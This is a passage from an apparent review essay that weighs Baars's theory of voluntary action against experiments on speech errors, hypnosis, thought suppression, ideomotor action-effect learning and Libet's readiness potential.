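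Later results don't settle how many nonwords it takes to change the standard. Corley, Brocklehurst and Moat (2011) used tongue twisters and found that the advantage for real words vanished when only half the items were nonwords, whereas in 1975 mixing in some real words had been enough to bring it back. In a bachelor's thesis, *The lexical bias effect in experimentally elicited Swedish phonological speech errors*, Roskvist (2025) adds that researchers have looked for the effect in only a few languages and haven't always found it.

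Taboo words provide better evidence of editing, because feedback should favour an obscene word as much as any other. Motley, Camden and Baars compared pairs such as "tool kits", which becomes obscene when the first sounds swap, with harmless pairs such as "tool carts". Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that people made fewer obscene slips than harmless ones. A later brain-imaging study found that the right inferior frontal gyrus, which many researchers associate with stopping actions, was more active on taboo trials. If that region does the stopping, blocking a plan may require active inhibition as well as a rival idea to displace it.

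The skin response to avoided taboo slips might only mean that people had noticed the hidden phrase. In *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome*, a 2024 study, people made fewer taboo slips than neutral ones and took longer to start speaking on taboo trials. The delay is weak evidence that the phrase also interfered with speaking, since surprise could slow people down too. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, found that the brain's electrical activity over the middle of the frontal scalp differed when people suppressed such slips.

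Some people with Tourette syndrome shout obscenities against their will, so studying the condition was a chance to test what happens when editing is weak. The researchers expected patients to make more taboo slips than other people. The patients made slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and there were too few slips overall to rule out a real difference.

Baars's prediction that distraction weakens editing has some support. Hamm, Junglas and Bredenkamp reported in 2004 that people made more slips when they had a second task to do. A general rise in slips is weak evidence, because distraction might disrupt the planning of speech without affecting editing. But when the participants were girls with anorexia, the second task sharply increased the slips related to their illness. This looks more like the release of words they normally held back, although it might also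 happen because words connected with a constant worry come to mind easily.

The slip experiments can't show that editing depends on consciousness, because Baars admits he can't be sure the suppressed plans were ever conscious. Evidence from brain damage makes his account harder to defend. If conscious speech reaches all the systems that can judge it, patients who understand speech well should notice their own mistakes when they hear them. Yet Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe patients who notice other people's errors and miss their own. One woman could barely understand speech sounds but still corrected many of her pronunciation errors, while ignoring her errors of meaning.

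Gauvin and Hartsuiker favour a model in which the speech system detects conflict between competing plans. This check needs no broadcast, since it happens within the system that is producing the words. Baars could keep his account for unexpected problems, such as the fly, that no speech system could detect by itself, but the account probably isn't needed for routine errors of sound.

### When practice weakens control

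Baars claims that people lose control of an action when they lose conscious access to its details. He relies on a 1979 experiment by Ellen Langer and Lois Imber, in which participants learned a two-part code for letters. B, for instance, became a triangle and the number 2. Some participants coded two sentences and could still describe the steps. Others coded six, by which time most people say they are no longer conscious of the steps.

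Langer and Imber then had everyone do an unrelated task. They gave some participants the title of "boss", others the title of "assistant" and the rest no title, though all did the same work. Afterwards everyone returned to the code. Assistants with more practice now made four times as many errors as before and took 40% longer, while assistants with less practice did as well as the bosses. Langer and Imber argue that the label made the assistants doubt their competence, and that those who could no longer observe their own steps could not correct the doubt.

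The experiment bears on editing only indirectly, because it measured how much a low-status title could impair performance, not whether people could detect a flaw in an action and stop it. The extra practice did not worsen performance in people without the title. Six sentences is also very little practice compared with the years of repetition behind a habit like smoking.

Another laboratory might not get the same result. Langer and Benevento had reported in 1978 that people did worse on a familiar task after being somebody's "assistant", but that work came from the same group. The most similar effect in later research is stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group is supposed to lower their performance. Large replications of it have been discouraging. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students in 2018 and found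 no such effect on girls' mathematics scores. A fourfold rise in errors is a large effect for a title given for a few minutes, and it needs independent confirmation before it can support a theory.

The claim that practice reduces conscious access has better support from research on golf. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr found in 2001 that expert golfers remembered less about a putt they had just made than novices did. But experts tend to putt worse when they have to attend to each part of the stroke, so bringing the details back into consciousness doesn't necessarily improve control.

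### Patients who use whatever is in reach

If an action goes ahead unless something blocks it, damage to the blocking systems should leave people acting on whatever their surroundings suggest. In 1983 the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who did something like this, which he called utilization behaviour. When he placed a jug of water and a glass in front of one patient, the patient poured some water and drank it. A patient already wearing spectacles would put a second pair on over the first.

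Lhermitte's patients may have been trying to please him. A doctor who silently hands someone a pair of spectacles seems to be asking him to put them on, and some patients said afterwards that they thought they were supposed to use the objects. Tim Shallice and colleagues avoided this problem in 1989 by leaving objects on a table while a patient was busy with other tasks. The patient picked them up and used them anyway. Other researchers have found that the behaviour is rare, even among people with frontal damage.

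The patients' behavior supports the general idea that seeing an object can start a familiar action and that the frontal lobes normally hold it back. It doesn't show whether a goal image comes between seeing the object and acting. Shallice proposes that the object activates a routine directly and that the supervisory system is too weak to suppress it.

These patients are also a difficult case for Baars's classification. They usually show no surprise at what they have done and may offer a reason for it, so by his test their acts are not countervoluntary. Brain damage can also cause an anarchic hand, which may unbutton a shirt that the other hand has just buttoned. People with this condition, by contrast, complain about the hand and sometimes hold it down. In Baars's terms, they can still detect the error because it violates their goals, but they can't stop it in time, while Lhermitte's patients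 may no longer have an effective goal for the action to violate.

### Hypnosis

Baars thinks hypnosis resembles absorption in a gripping film, except that the hypnotist supplies the ideas. The suggestion that an arm is rising becomes a goal image, nothing competes with it, and the arm goes up. People often feel that the arm moved by itself. Baars thinks they are noticing something true of every action, because nobody is conscious of how a goal moves the muscles.

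This explains why almost any ritual can induce hypnosis, as long as the person believes in it and relaxes. It does less to explain why only 10 to 25% of people are highly hypnotisable, and Baars says the reasons are unclear. Many people become absorbed in films, and later studies have found that a general tendency to become absorbed predicts hypnotisability only weakly.

In 2007, Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner proposed a rival explanation called cold control theory. In their view, a hypnotised person raises his arm intentionally, using the same control as always, but falsely believes he isn't doing it on purpose. They think hypnosis changes only the person's awareness of his own intention, whereas Baars thinks it weakens the competition that normally controls action.

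The Stroop task partly separates the two accounts. People name the ink colour of a word, and they slow down when the word names a different colour because they can't help reading it. In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues told highly hypnotisable people, under hypnosis, that the words they would see later would look like meaningless symbols. The slowing disappeared. If hypnosis only reduced the competition against automatic acts, it shouldn't have helped people overcome an act as strongly automatic as reading. In 2006 Raz and colleagues found that the suggestion also worked without a hypnotic induction.

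Baars could answer that the suggestion became an unopposed goal and suppressed reading. But a goal strong enough to stop people from reading is hard to distinguish from the ordinary control that cold control theory claims they are using.

Brain imaging gives Baars more support. In 1988 he wrote that researchers had found no reliable sign of hypnosis in the brain. In 2017 a group at Stanford scanned 57 people, selected from 545 for being either very easy or very hard to hypnotise. In the easily hypnotised group, hypnosis reduced activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that many researchers think responds to conflict between possible actions. Reduced activity there would fit a state of low competition, though imaging results on hypnosis have varied considerably between laboratories.

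### Blocking a thought or repairing it

Competing systems stop a faulty goal by driving it out of the workspace, but they can correct it only if it stays there long enough for many of them to work on it. So the faster they block a goal, the less chance they have to improve it.

In *Lexical bias re-re-visited*, Nooteboom (2005) removed the time pressure from a slip experiment and found that other errors replaced many of the expected swaps. Someone about to say "gad bame" might instead say "gas bait", a pair he had read a moment earlier. If Nooteboom is right that the speaker had caught and rejected the first error, the speaker blocked that error but did not correct it.

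Baars thinks something similar keeps phobias and obsessions going. A man afraid of flying sees an image of his plane in flames and pushes it away at once. Because the image never lasts, no other system can change it, and it comes back just as frightening. If he let it stay, he might be able to run the scene backwards until the wreckage came together and the plane flew on.

Baars applies this to wishes that people disown. A man who feels guilty about sex suppresses a sexual thought so fast that he can't report it, but the thought may still last long enough to trigger a prepared slip. Motley, Camden and Baars found more sexual slips among men who scored high on a measure of sexual guilt. Unlike Freud, Baars thinks ordinary voluntary control could produce such slips without any deep conflict. Guilty men may also just think about sex more anxiously, which would bring sexual words to mind.

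His main clinical evidence is that deliberately practising a symptom can remove it. In one treatment, children who stuttered had to stutter on purpose for 30 seconds each time they did it by accident. Baars reports a success rate of 75%, often within a day or two. He mentions no comparison group, and some children stop stuttering without treatment. Exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear, has much stronger support. But it may work because patients learn that the disaster they expect doesn't happen, whether or not they change the image.

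Daniel Wegner gave a different explanation of why unwanted thoughts return. In 1987 he and his colleagues asked people to avoid thinking of a white bear for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they failed. When these people were later free to think about the bear, they did so more often than people who had been free to from the start. Wegner argued that suppression combines a deliberate search for something else to think about with an automatic check for the forbidden thought, which keeps that thought ready to return. In his theory the checking brings the thought back, whereas Baars attributes its return to a lack of time for repair.

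In 2001, Abramowitz, Tolin and Street pooled the controlled studies and found that thoughts do rebound after suppression, but the effect is small to moderate. A 2023 study by Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson is a problem for both theories. They trained 120 people in 16 countries for three days. Some practised looking at a reminder of something they feared while keeping the thought out of mind, and others did the same with neutral events. The fears that people suppressed became less vivid and less upsetting, with no sign of a rebound.

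Baars's theory predicts that an image will keep its force if a person blocks it every time it appears, but these images lost some of their force. The participants kept looking at the reminder, so they were not avoiding the subject altogether, which may distinguish their practice from the frightened flyer's. But the image itself spent almost no time in consciousness, and on Baars's account it would have needed that time to change.

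## Laboratory tests of whether imagined effects trigger movements

The Chevreul pendulum is a small weight on a string that a person holds between finger and thumb. If the person imagines the weight swinging from side to side, it often starts to do so, even though their hand feels still to them. The French chemist Michel-Eugène Chevreul described the effect in 1833. His pendulum swung over a dish of mercury and came to rest when a sheet of glass lay between them. But the glass made no difference when he was blindfolded and couldn't tell whether it was there. He concluded that his expectations were moving his hand without his noticing.

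The movements can be tiny because their effects add up. A 25-centimetre pendulum takes about one second to swing there and back, so a hand that drifts slightly in the same rhythm pushes it a little further each time. Cantergi, Awasthi and Friedman measured these movements in 2021 and found that success depended on how much the fingers moved and how long the pendulum was.

In 1998 Daniel Wegner, Matthew Ansfield and Daniel Pilloff asked people to hold a pendulum steady, and told some of them not to let it swing in a particular direction. It tended to swing in the forbidden direction, especially if they were also counting backwards in threes or holding a brick in the other hand. This is close to the distraction tests Baars proposed. But a hand holding a pendulum constantly makes small corrections, and the idea of a direction may only bias them.

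Shin and colleagues count the pendulum, like Ouija boards and dowsing rods, as anecdotal evidence, and say there has been a lack of rigorous experiments showing that thought alone can drive the muscles. That is a little harsh on Wegner's experiment, though his result doesn't separate three claims that ideomotor researchers often treat as one.

- **Learning:** people acquire two-way links between their movements and the effects of those movements.
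- **Selection:** anticipating an effect helps a person to select the movement that produces it.
- **Triggering:** an idea of the effect is enough to start the movement.

Baars's default execution is the claim that an imagined effect triggers the movement unless something effective competes with it. Someone could accept the claims about learning and selection and still hold that every movement needs a separate command to start it.

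### Learning what a key press does

In 2001 Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel published what became a standard test of the learning claim. In the first phase, each participant presses a left or right key 200 times, choosing freely but using both about equally often. One key always produces a low tone and the other a high tone, but the experimenter says the tones don't matter.

In the second phase, the tones come before the key presses. In one version, half the participants must answer each tone with the key that used to produce it, and the rest must use the other key. Elsner and Hommel found that the group that kept the old pairing responded faster. In another version, participants press whichever key they like after each tone. If they have linked each tone to its key, they should choose the matching key more than half the time. On half the trials, a bell signals them not to press either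 key, which discourages them from choosing one in advance.

Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, repeated the free-choice version at four German universities. The 110 people in the analysis chose the matching key 57.5% of the time, but were hardly any faster when they did so (671 milliseconds compared with 675). The standardised effect size for the choices (the average effect divided by its spread across people) was 0.49, about half the original 0.94. The original experiments in this field often had fewer than twenty participants, and effects found in small experiments tend to be overestimates.

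Participants also varied widely around this average, choosing the matching key on 25% to 99% of trials. Seven chose it on more than 90% of trials, probably because they had adopted a rule, such as pressing left for the low tone. When Janczyk and colleagues excluded these seven, the average fell to 54.7%, still reliably above chance.

In *Ideomotor Action*, Sun, Custers and colleagues (2020) told some participants nothing about the tones and explained to others which key went with which tone. The uninformed group chose the matching key 61% of the time and the informed group 70%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Most people were near 50%, while a smaller number almost always chose the matching key. When asked afterwards which key had made which tone, 85% of participants answered correctly. People had evidently learned the pairings without instruction, but some may have used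 this knowledge on purpose.

In *Is there hierarchical generalization in response-effect learning?*, Eichfelder, Franz and Janczyk (2022) report a similar split in a group they studied. They doubt that these choices are a valid measure of automatic links, and cite a mouse-tracking study in which some people had decided where to go before the cue appeared. The cue affected only those who decided after it appeared.

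Learning may also depend on what people are trying to do. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment by Eder and Dignath that mixed learning and testing. People showed learning if they were told to learn the effects or to produce them on purpose, but not if they were told to ignore them or merely attend to them. This result counts against the assumption that links form regardless of intention.

People quickly learn which movement has which effect, and one study found signs of this learning after only eight repetitions. But these experiments don't establish that people store the knowledge as a link that runs automatically from effect to movement, because someone who simply knows the rule can apply it in either direction.

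### When the old effect comes first

In Elsner and Hommel's second phase, the person hears the tone before he moves. He doesn't have to imagine it, and he might respond to it as a driver responds to a traffic light.

Cox and Hasselman (2013), in *The Case of Watson vs. James*, argue that the tone following a key press becomes a signal to lift the finger. They noticed that every key press ends with a release, which other researchers had ignored. The tone sounds after the press but before the release, so it could come to trigger the release through ordinary conditioning of the kind Watson believed in, without any link running backwards from the tone to the press.

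First, 25 students pressed one key for the letter X and another for O, and each press produced its own tone. Later, a tone also sounded at the same moment as the letter. People were 14 to 15 milliseconds slower to press when the tone belonged to the other key. They were also slower to release the key by about the same amount, although no tone had ever followed a release. In a second set of experiments, people either pressed a key and held it down, or began with both keys down and released one. The differences shrank to 5 and 6 milliseconds and were no longer reliable.

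In the last and most direct comparison, another 120 students learned the tones by pressing and releasing keys in the ordinary way. Some then responded to the tones only by pressing keys, and the others only by releasing them. Keeping the old pairing helped those who released a key but not those who pressed one, as Cox and Hasselman had predicted.

Each of the four groups had only 30 people, and the contrast between pressing and releasing was barely statistically significant (p = 0.033), which is weak support for replacing one theory with another. The more general objection doesn't depend on this result. An experiment that plays the tone cannot show that imagining it would have the same effect, whether the tone is linked to the press or the release.

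Sun and colleagues also ran three experiments in which people could not choose which key to press. In one, a rule told people which key to press for each tone, and the rule switched halfway through. In the other two, people responded to which side of a ring had a gap while an irrelevant tone played. If previously learned effects trigger movements, people should respond more slowly when the tone doesn't match the correct key.

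| Experiment | People analysed | Extra time when tone and response mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and Hasselman, letter with tone | 25 | 14 to 15 ms |
| Sun and colleagues, tone alone | 47 | −3 ms |
| Sun and colleagues, ring with tone | 54 | −2 ms |
| Sun and colleagues, ring with tone, repeated | 186 | −0.2 ms |

None of Sun's three differences was reliable. A true average effect of more than about 2 milliseconds in either direction is unlikely, given the spread of scores in the largest experiment. In the experiment with tones alone, people made more errors in the first block if the rule contradicted what they had learned, but Sun and colleagues suspect that having to switch to a new rule caused this.

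Cox and Hasselman may have found a delay where Sun did not because, in their first experiment, each letter had always appeared with the same key and tone. People may have linked the tone to the letter, and a familiar pair is easier to respond to. Sun's ring was new in the test phase, so no such link could make responding easier.

Baars could answer that the instruction to respond to the ring was a competing goal, which suppressed any movement the tone had begun to trigger. Sun and colleagues consider this possibility but think it more plausible that the links were never strong enough to trigger anything. Suppression would have had to cancel the effect almost exactly, without slowing the matching responses or speeding the mismatched ones, or people would have had to shut the tones out completely.

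### Anticipating an effect before it happens

Wilfried Kunde's 2001 experiment avoids the objection about cues because the effect never comes before the movement. A person sees a coloured circle and, depending on its colour, presses one of four keys arranged in a row. Each press lights up one of four boxes in a row on the screen. The box is in the same position as the key for half of the experiment and two places away for the other half. The task is the same throughout, and the clock stops when the person presses the key, before the box lights up.

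Ten people took part originally, and they responded faster when key and box matched. Janczyk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120.

| Order of the two halves | Mean time, matching box | Mean time, mismatched box |
|---|---|---|
| Matching first | 650 ms | 671 ms |
| Mismatched first | 620 ms | 628 ms |

On average, a mismatch slowed responses by 15 milliseconds. The effect size was 0.33, compared with 0.96 in the original study. The small difference is still interesting because the light was irrelevant to the task and hadn't yet appeared. The obvious explanation is that people anticipated the light, and expecting it on the left made it easier to select a key on the left.

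Shin and colleagues raise another possibility, that compatible feedback improves performance in general. The pairing of keys and boxes stayed the same for 240 trials at a time, so a light in the wrong place after every press might make people hesitate on the next trial even if they anticipated nothing. Error rates hardly differed between the two conditions, but that doesn't rule out hesitation. An experimenter could test this by changing the pairing unpredictably from trial to trial and announcing it just before each response. If the difference remained, it could not come from general discomfort with a block of mismatched lights.

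The timing of the effect matters for Baars's theory. When Janczyk and colleagues divided the responses into five groups by speed, the fastest fifth showed no reliable effect, and the delay caused by a mismatch grew as responses became slower. If people had to imagine the light before they could press, a mismatch should have slowed even their fastest presses. They may instead have anticipated the feel of the finger going down, which James called a resident effect. The experiment therefore supports the idea that anticipating a light can influence a choice, but not the idea that people must anticipate the light in order to choose.

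Researchers have found similar effects when soft and forceful presses produce tones of different loudness, and when short and long presses produce tones of different duration. The effects tend to be larger when the outcome matters to the task. Janczyk and colleagues mention a study of touchless gestures that found no such effect.

### The theory of event coding

Hommel, Jochen Müsseler, Gisa Aschersleben and Wolfgang Prinz proposed a general explanation, the theory of event coding, in 2001. In this theory, the mind represents perception and movement in the same terms, whereas older theories treated them as separate stages with a translation step between them. Each representation is a bundle of features such as "left", "loud" or "long", called an event file. Seeing a light on the left and planning to press the left key both use the code for "left", so activating enough features of an action's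 expected result can prepare the action.

The theory also makes the surprising prediction that a person about to press a left key should find it harder to recognise an arrow pointing left, because the mind has already bound "left" into the plan and that feature is less available for anything else. Janczyk and colleagues tested this with arrows that appeared too briefly to see easily. People identified 56.8% of the arrows that pointed the same way as the planned press and 62.6% of those that pointed the other way. The prediction may be right, but this is weak evidence for it, because the effect size was only 0.16, compared with 0.61 in the original experiment, and its 95% confidence interval just included zero.

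*Theory of Event Coding (TEC) V2.0* (Hommel, 2019) updates the theory by giving a larger role to current goals, which affect how far people bind features together and retrieve them later. This brings the theory closer to Baars's, in which goal contexts determine what an image leads to. It also makes the process less automatic than the strong version of ideomotor theory requires.

Pfister, Janczyk and Kunde (2013), in *Action effects in perception and action*, point out that the mind must hold an anticipated effect somewhere, and that ideomotor researchers have paid little attention to working memory, the most likely place. Baars may be able to fill this gap, since his theory would place the anticipated effect in the global workspace. None of the experiments so far in this section shows that it was there, because we can't tell from the speed of key presses whether anyone was conscious of an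 image.

### Do the links extend to new images?

In Baars's theory, many different images can send a person to the kitchen, and few of them will exactly match something that happened the last time he went. If people learn to link movements only to particular effects, a new image of the same kind of effect will not trigger the movement.

In 2003 Hommel, Alonso and Fuentes reported that the links generalise. People whose key presses had produced the words "chair" and "dog" later responded faster to "furniture" and "animal" when the required key was the one that had produced the related word. Eichfelder and colleagues tried to confirm this with 100 people, using German words and a free-choice test. People whose key presses had produced the category words themselves later preferred the matching keys. The other group had produced "chair" and "cat", and their choices were close to chance when they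 saw the category words.

A conventional test showed a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.027), but a Bayesian analysis showed that the data were only about twice as likely with a difference as without one. The experiment therefore neither supports generalisation nor rules it out. People who had seen the same words before could also have adopted a deliberate rule more easily, so the result may reflect strategies more than links.

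Other studies with Kunde's design support the same conclusion. In one, people said a German word such as *Schwein* and then received its English translation, "pig", as the effect. A matching translation did not speed up their responses, but a matching effect in the same language did, perhaps because it sounded like the word they said.

These experiments concern categories of words, not layers of goals, so they don't test Baars's Dominant Goal Hierarchy. They do suggest that anticipated effects help people select movements mainly through concrete features such as place, loudness or sound. For such features, there is good support for this claim. The influence on selection is small, but it appears before the outcome does, and a much larger replication also found it.

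People may be able to learn only a limited amount in this way, even with simple tones. Eichfelder and colleagues cite an experiment by Watson and others that used four effects instead of the usual two, in which people showed no preference for the matching keys.

### From an idea to a movement

Shin and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments to test the effect of an idea directly. Participants saw a grey square and heard a tone at the same time, then pressed one of two keys to say whether the presentation had been long or short. They didn't know that the computer was recording how long they held the key down. In the first experiment, they held it down for an average of 132 milliseconds when they correctly answered "long" and 111 milliseconds when they correctly answered "short".

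Participants might have been copying the stimulus's duration, so Shin and colleagues then used six durations from 85 to 165 milliseconds. The presses fell into two groups, at 109 to 114 milliseconds for the three short stimuli and 138 to 144 for the three long ones, rather than growing longer in small, even steps as copying would predict. Press length also followed people's judgments when those were wrong. People who misjudged a 115-millisecond stimulus as long held the key for 135 milliseconds, and those who misjudged a 135-millisecond stimulus as short held it for 115.

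A second group showed the same result. Another group judged whether the square was bright or dim, and this judgement had no effect on how long they pressed. But their presses lengthened gradually, from 122 to 136 milliseconds, as the stimulus lasted longer.

This is good evidence that a judgement can affect a movement without the person intending it to. Shin and colleagues go further and conclude that an idea alone is enough to generate the corresponding motor signals. However, the task required their participants to press a key on every trial, so the idea "long" changed how they pressed but did not make them press.

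It is also unclear whether the idea was as abstract as Shin and colleagues believe. In the first experiments, a correct key press played a tone for as long as the key was held down, at the same pitch as the stimulus tone. Someone who had just decided that the stimulus was long may have expected to hear a long tone. If so, these experiments demonstrate anticipation of an action effect, which ideomotor researchers had already studied. Repeating them with silent keys would help separate the influence of the abstract idea from that of the expected tone.

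Better evidence of unintended movement comes from a laboratory version of James's billiard spectators. In 2001 Knuf, Aschersleben and Prinz had people steer a ball towards a target on a screen, then watch it travel once they could no longer influence it. When the ball was going to miss, they tended to move in the direction that would have corrected its path. No one had told them to move at that moment, but they had just been steering and badly wanted a hit, so an intention to steer may have persisted after it became useless.

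### Imagining a movement without making it

Athletes and musicians rehearse movements in their heads while keeping still, which seems to contradict the claim that imagined effects trigger movements. James's answer was that such a person is also thinking of not moving. Some physiological evidence suggests that imagining a movement prepares it. A magnetic pulse to the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch more strongly if the person is imagining a movement that uses it. Recordings from the muscles during imagery are less consistent. Some laboratories have found faint activity, and others none.

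If muscles showed no activity while people imagined a movement, that would be a serious problem for James, who said that even a blocked idea produces the beginnings of its movement. It would be less of a problem for Baars, because he allows competing goals to stop an action completely, and participants in these experiments have usually adopted such a goal by agreeing to keep still.

In 2002 Schwoebel, Boronat and Coslett described a man with damage to both parietal lobes who, when asked only to imagine moving his hands, moved them without knowing it. This would be expected if healthy people actively hold back the movements they imagine and he had lost the ability to do so. But he was a single patient, and the damage may have changed how he did the task. If he could no longer imagine a movement without starting it, the problem lay in how he formed the image, not in a failure to hold back a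 movement that a healthy person would have held back.

Imagery is difficult to test without this competition. Asking people to keep still gives them a reason not to move, while telling them they may move invites them to decide to move. An experimenter could instead say nothing about moving and make the image part of another task, such as judging which of two actions takes longer. Faint activity in the muscles used in the imagined action would support James, though it would not be a completed action.

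### Can a direct link do enough?

The simulations by Herbort and Butz address the separate question of whether direct links could control ordinary behaviour even if ideas did trigger movements. The failures of their simple network show where such links are inadequate.

One difficulty is that the same result may have several causes. A paper plane may fly the same short distance after a weak throw or an overly strong one. The network could store both throws as long as it represented each one precisely. When the representations of neighbouring throws overlapped, as signals in real nervous systems do, the network confused those throws and could no longer produce some distances.

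Timing is another problem. A thrown ball passes through many heights, and the network linked the throw to all of them. In one version of the task, it chose an inefficient throw three times out of four, though the ball usually reached the intended height. When links could form only within a shorter period, the network chose more efficient throws but failed to learn effects that came later. Herbort and Butz see this failure as partly supporting the theory, since people also learn poorly when an effect is delayed.

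The network had more difficulty with goals that required a sequence of actions. For example, to throw the ball as high as possible, the simulated child first had to lower his arm. With twelve possible actions, the network reached goals that required at least two steps only about two times in three, even after 10,000 learning episodes. When a goal needed three or more, it failed almost every time. This was mainly because random practice rarely produces a useful sequence, so the network had few successes to learn from. It did slightly better when it practised by aiming at goals of its own.

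Most of these failures don't count against Baars's theory, because its processors can interpret a goal and don't depend on a single learned link. For the same reason, evidence for a direct link between a tone and a key press is of little use in testing the process he describes.

Studies of brain activity also leave open how direct the link is. Herbort and Butz cite studies in which hearing or seeing the effect of an earlier action activated motor areas, but it could have activated them indirectly, through other processes. Triggering therefore has the weakest support of the three claims. A thought can alter a movement that is already under way, and the results with the pendulum and the ball suggest that it can sometimes produce small unintended movements. Evidence that a thought can start a complete voluntary action without a further command is still missing.

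## Whether the goal image has to be conscious

The claim that the idea of an effect can trigger a movement leaves open whether that idea must be conscious. Baars thinks it must be, at least when the action is new or unusual. In his theory, only a broadcast from the workspace can recruit the processors for such an action, so its goal must be conscious, if only for an instant.

There is good evidence that conscious goals influence action, but Baars's premise is a stronger claim. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of "if-then" plans, such as "If it is eight o'clock on Monday, I will go for a run". People who formed such a plan did considerably better at reaching their goals (a standardised effect of 0.65). But these experiments compare people who have a plan with people who don't. To test Baars's premise, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same goal and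 make only one group conscious of it.

### Libet's clock

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the experiment that people most often cite against conscious control. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage over the motor areas that usually precedes a voluntary movement.

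| Event | Average time before the movement |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, if the person had roughly planned when to move | 1,000 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, if he had not | 550 ms |
| He feels the urge to move | 200 ms |

The brain therefore seemed to start preparing an unplanned movement about 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to make it. The reported times are rough, because people find it hard to match an inner event to a moving spot. When Libet had participants time a faint tap on the skin instead, they placed it about 50 milliseconds too early, an error too small to explain the 350-millisecond difference.

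Libet thought consciousness still had a role, because a person who becomes aware of an urge has about a tenth of a second to veto it. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* explains that this would preserve some moral responsibility, since someone who feels an urge to hit another person could still stop himself. A veto would not help much when the right thing to do is to act. Libet's evidence for the veto was that the readiness potential built up and then faded when people prepared to move at a set time and cancelled at the last moment. But he had told them beforehand to cancel, so they may never have fully intended to move. The veto might also have unconscious causes, as the urge did.

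Baars's veto is different because unconscious systems do the editing and the decision to stop can begin outside awareness. Libet's result is a problem for his theory only if the readiness potential shows that processors have begun to prepare a movement before its goal becomes conscious.

In 1988 Baars replied that this can't be true of every action, because people often know what they are going to do seconds or hours beforehand. A reader can decide to turn the page, say so, and then turn it. Baars is right that Libet's timings don't apply to all voluntary acts, but foreseeing an act doesn't prove that the conscious thought triggers it. That reader may still begin to reach for the page before he is aware of starting.

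A better reply is that Libet's participants had done the part that needed consciousness before they moved. Pierson and Trout (2005), in *What is Consciousness For?*, argue that participants made the real decision when they accepted the terms of the experiment, and that the finger movements followed as a delayed, automatic result. They use this to defend a strong form of free will, but the reply doesn't depend on that view. In Baars's terms, the instructions produced a conscious goal and set up a goal context, leaving only the timing of each movement open. A wrist flex is also hardly a new action by the fortieth repetition. Libet's experiment therefore bears much more on the fiat, the "go" signal, than on the claim that a new goal has to be conscious.

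Consequential choices may not produce the same brain activity as arbitrary ones. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. In some trials the chosen charity stood to receive $1,000, while in others both stood to receive $500 whichever one the person chose. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or nearly so, before the consequential ones.

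### A decision or a drift?

Libet assumed that the start of the readiness potential marked the start of a decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that much of it comes from random fluctuations in brain activity. In their model, the level of activity, x, changes by a small amount at each moment:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise.

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. The push alone would bring x to about I/k and hold it there, a little below the threshold for movement. The person moves when a chance fluctuation carries x over the threshold.

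Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. In this model the average has to rise before the movement, because people move only when the activity has drifted upwards. Averaging a share price over the weeks before each record high would also show a steady climb, even if the price had moved at random.

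Schurger and his colleagues tested the idea by playing clicks while people waited to move spontaneously and asking them to respond to each click as fast as possible. The fastest responses tended to follow clicks that came when the electrical signal had already drifted negative, as it should if the person happened to be close to the threshold.

If they are right, the brain commits to moving only at the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when people report the urge. This removes most of the conflict between Libet's timings and Baars's theory. It does not support the theory, though, because in the model noise carries the system over the threshold and a conscious image plays no part. The model also describes an unusual situation, in which a person has no reason to move now instead of a second later.

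Other findings can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, a 2021 neurofeedback study, people saw the size of their readiness potential after each movement and tried to make it smaller. The researchers found no evidence that they could. The potential may be a necessary step towards movement, as Libet would have expected, or an unavoidable result of moving when brain activity happens to be high.

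*The Compass of Commitment* (2025) interprets the readiness potential as a marker of inhibitory control, the effort of holding back movements that conflict with one's goals. This interpretation would fit Baars's suggestion that timing processors restrain a prepared action until the right moment, but the noise account does not require such restraint.

In 2025, Jean-Paul Noel and colleagues reported a more direct result from a paralysed person with electrodes in the primary motor cortex. A computer read the signals and stimulated the muscles to move the person's hand. Neurons in the motor cortex fired at about the time the person reported intending to move. Awareness of an intention may therefore arise together with the motor command rather than long after it, although the study had only one participant and the timings again depend on introspection.

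### How late can a person stop?

In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment as a game against a computer. After a green light came on, the player waited about two seconds and could then press a floor button with his foot whenever he liked. He earned points if he pressed it before a red light appeared. At first the red light came on at random. Later it was controlled by a program, trained on each player's brain recordings, that turned it on when it detected a readiness potential.

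Players could usually cancel a movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun. If the light came later, they started moving anyway, but sometimes stopped before the button was fully down. A readiness potential therefore doesn't make a movement inevitable. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, the group's own account, this point of no return probably varies from trial to trial, and it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether a person has passed it.

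The 200 milliseconds may reflect the time it takes to stop more than the process of deciding. People need about that long to stop in Logan and Cowan's task too, so they can't respond in time to a later red light, whatever stage their preparation has reached. *Probing for Intentions* contrasts this figure with the 130 milliseconds that Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett found by a different method. A 2024 stop-signal study, *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, suggests that the limit depends more on the level of activity than on timing. Participants sometimes began to release the pressure on a sensor and still stopped, as long as the force had not dropped below a certain threshold.

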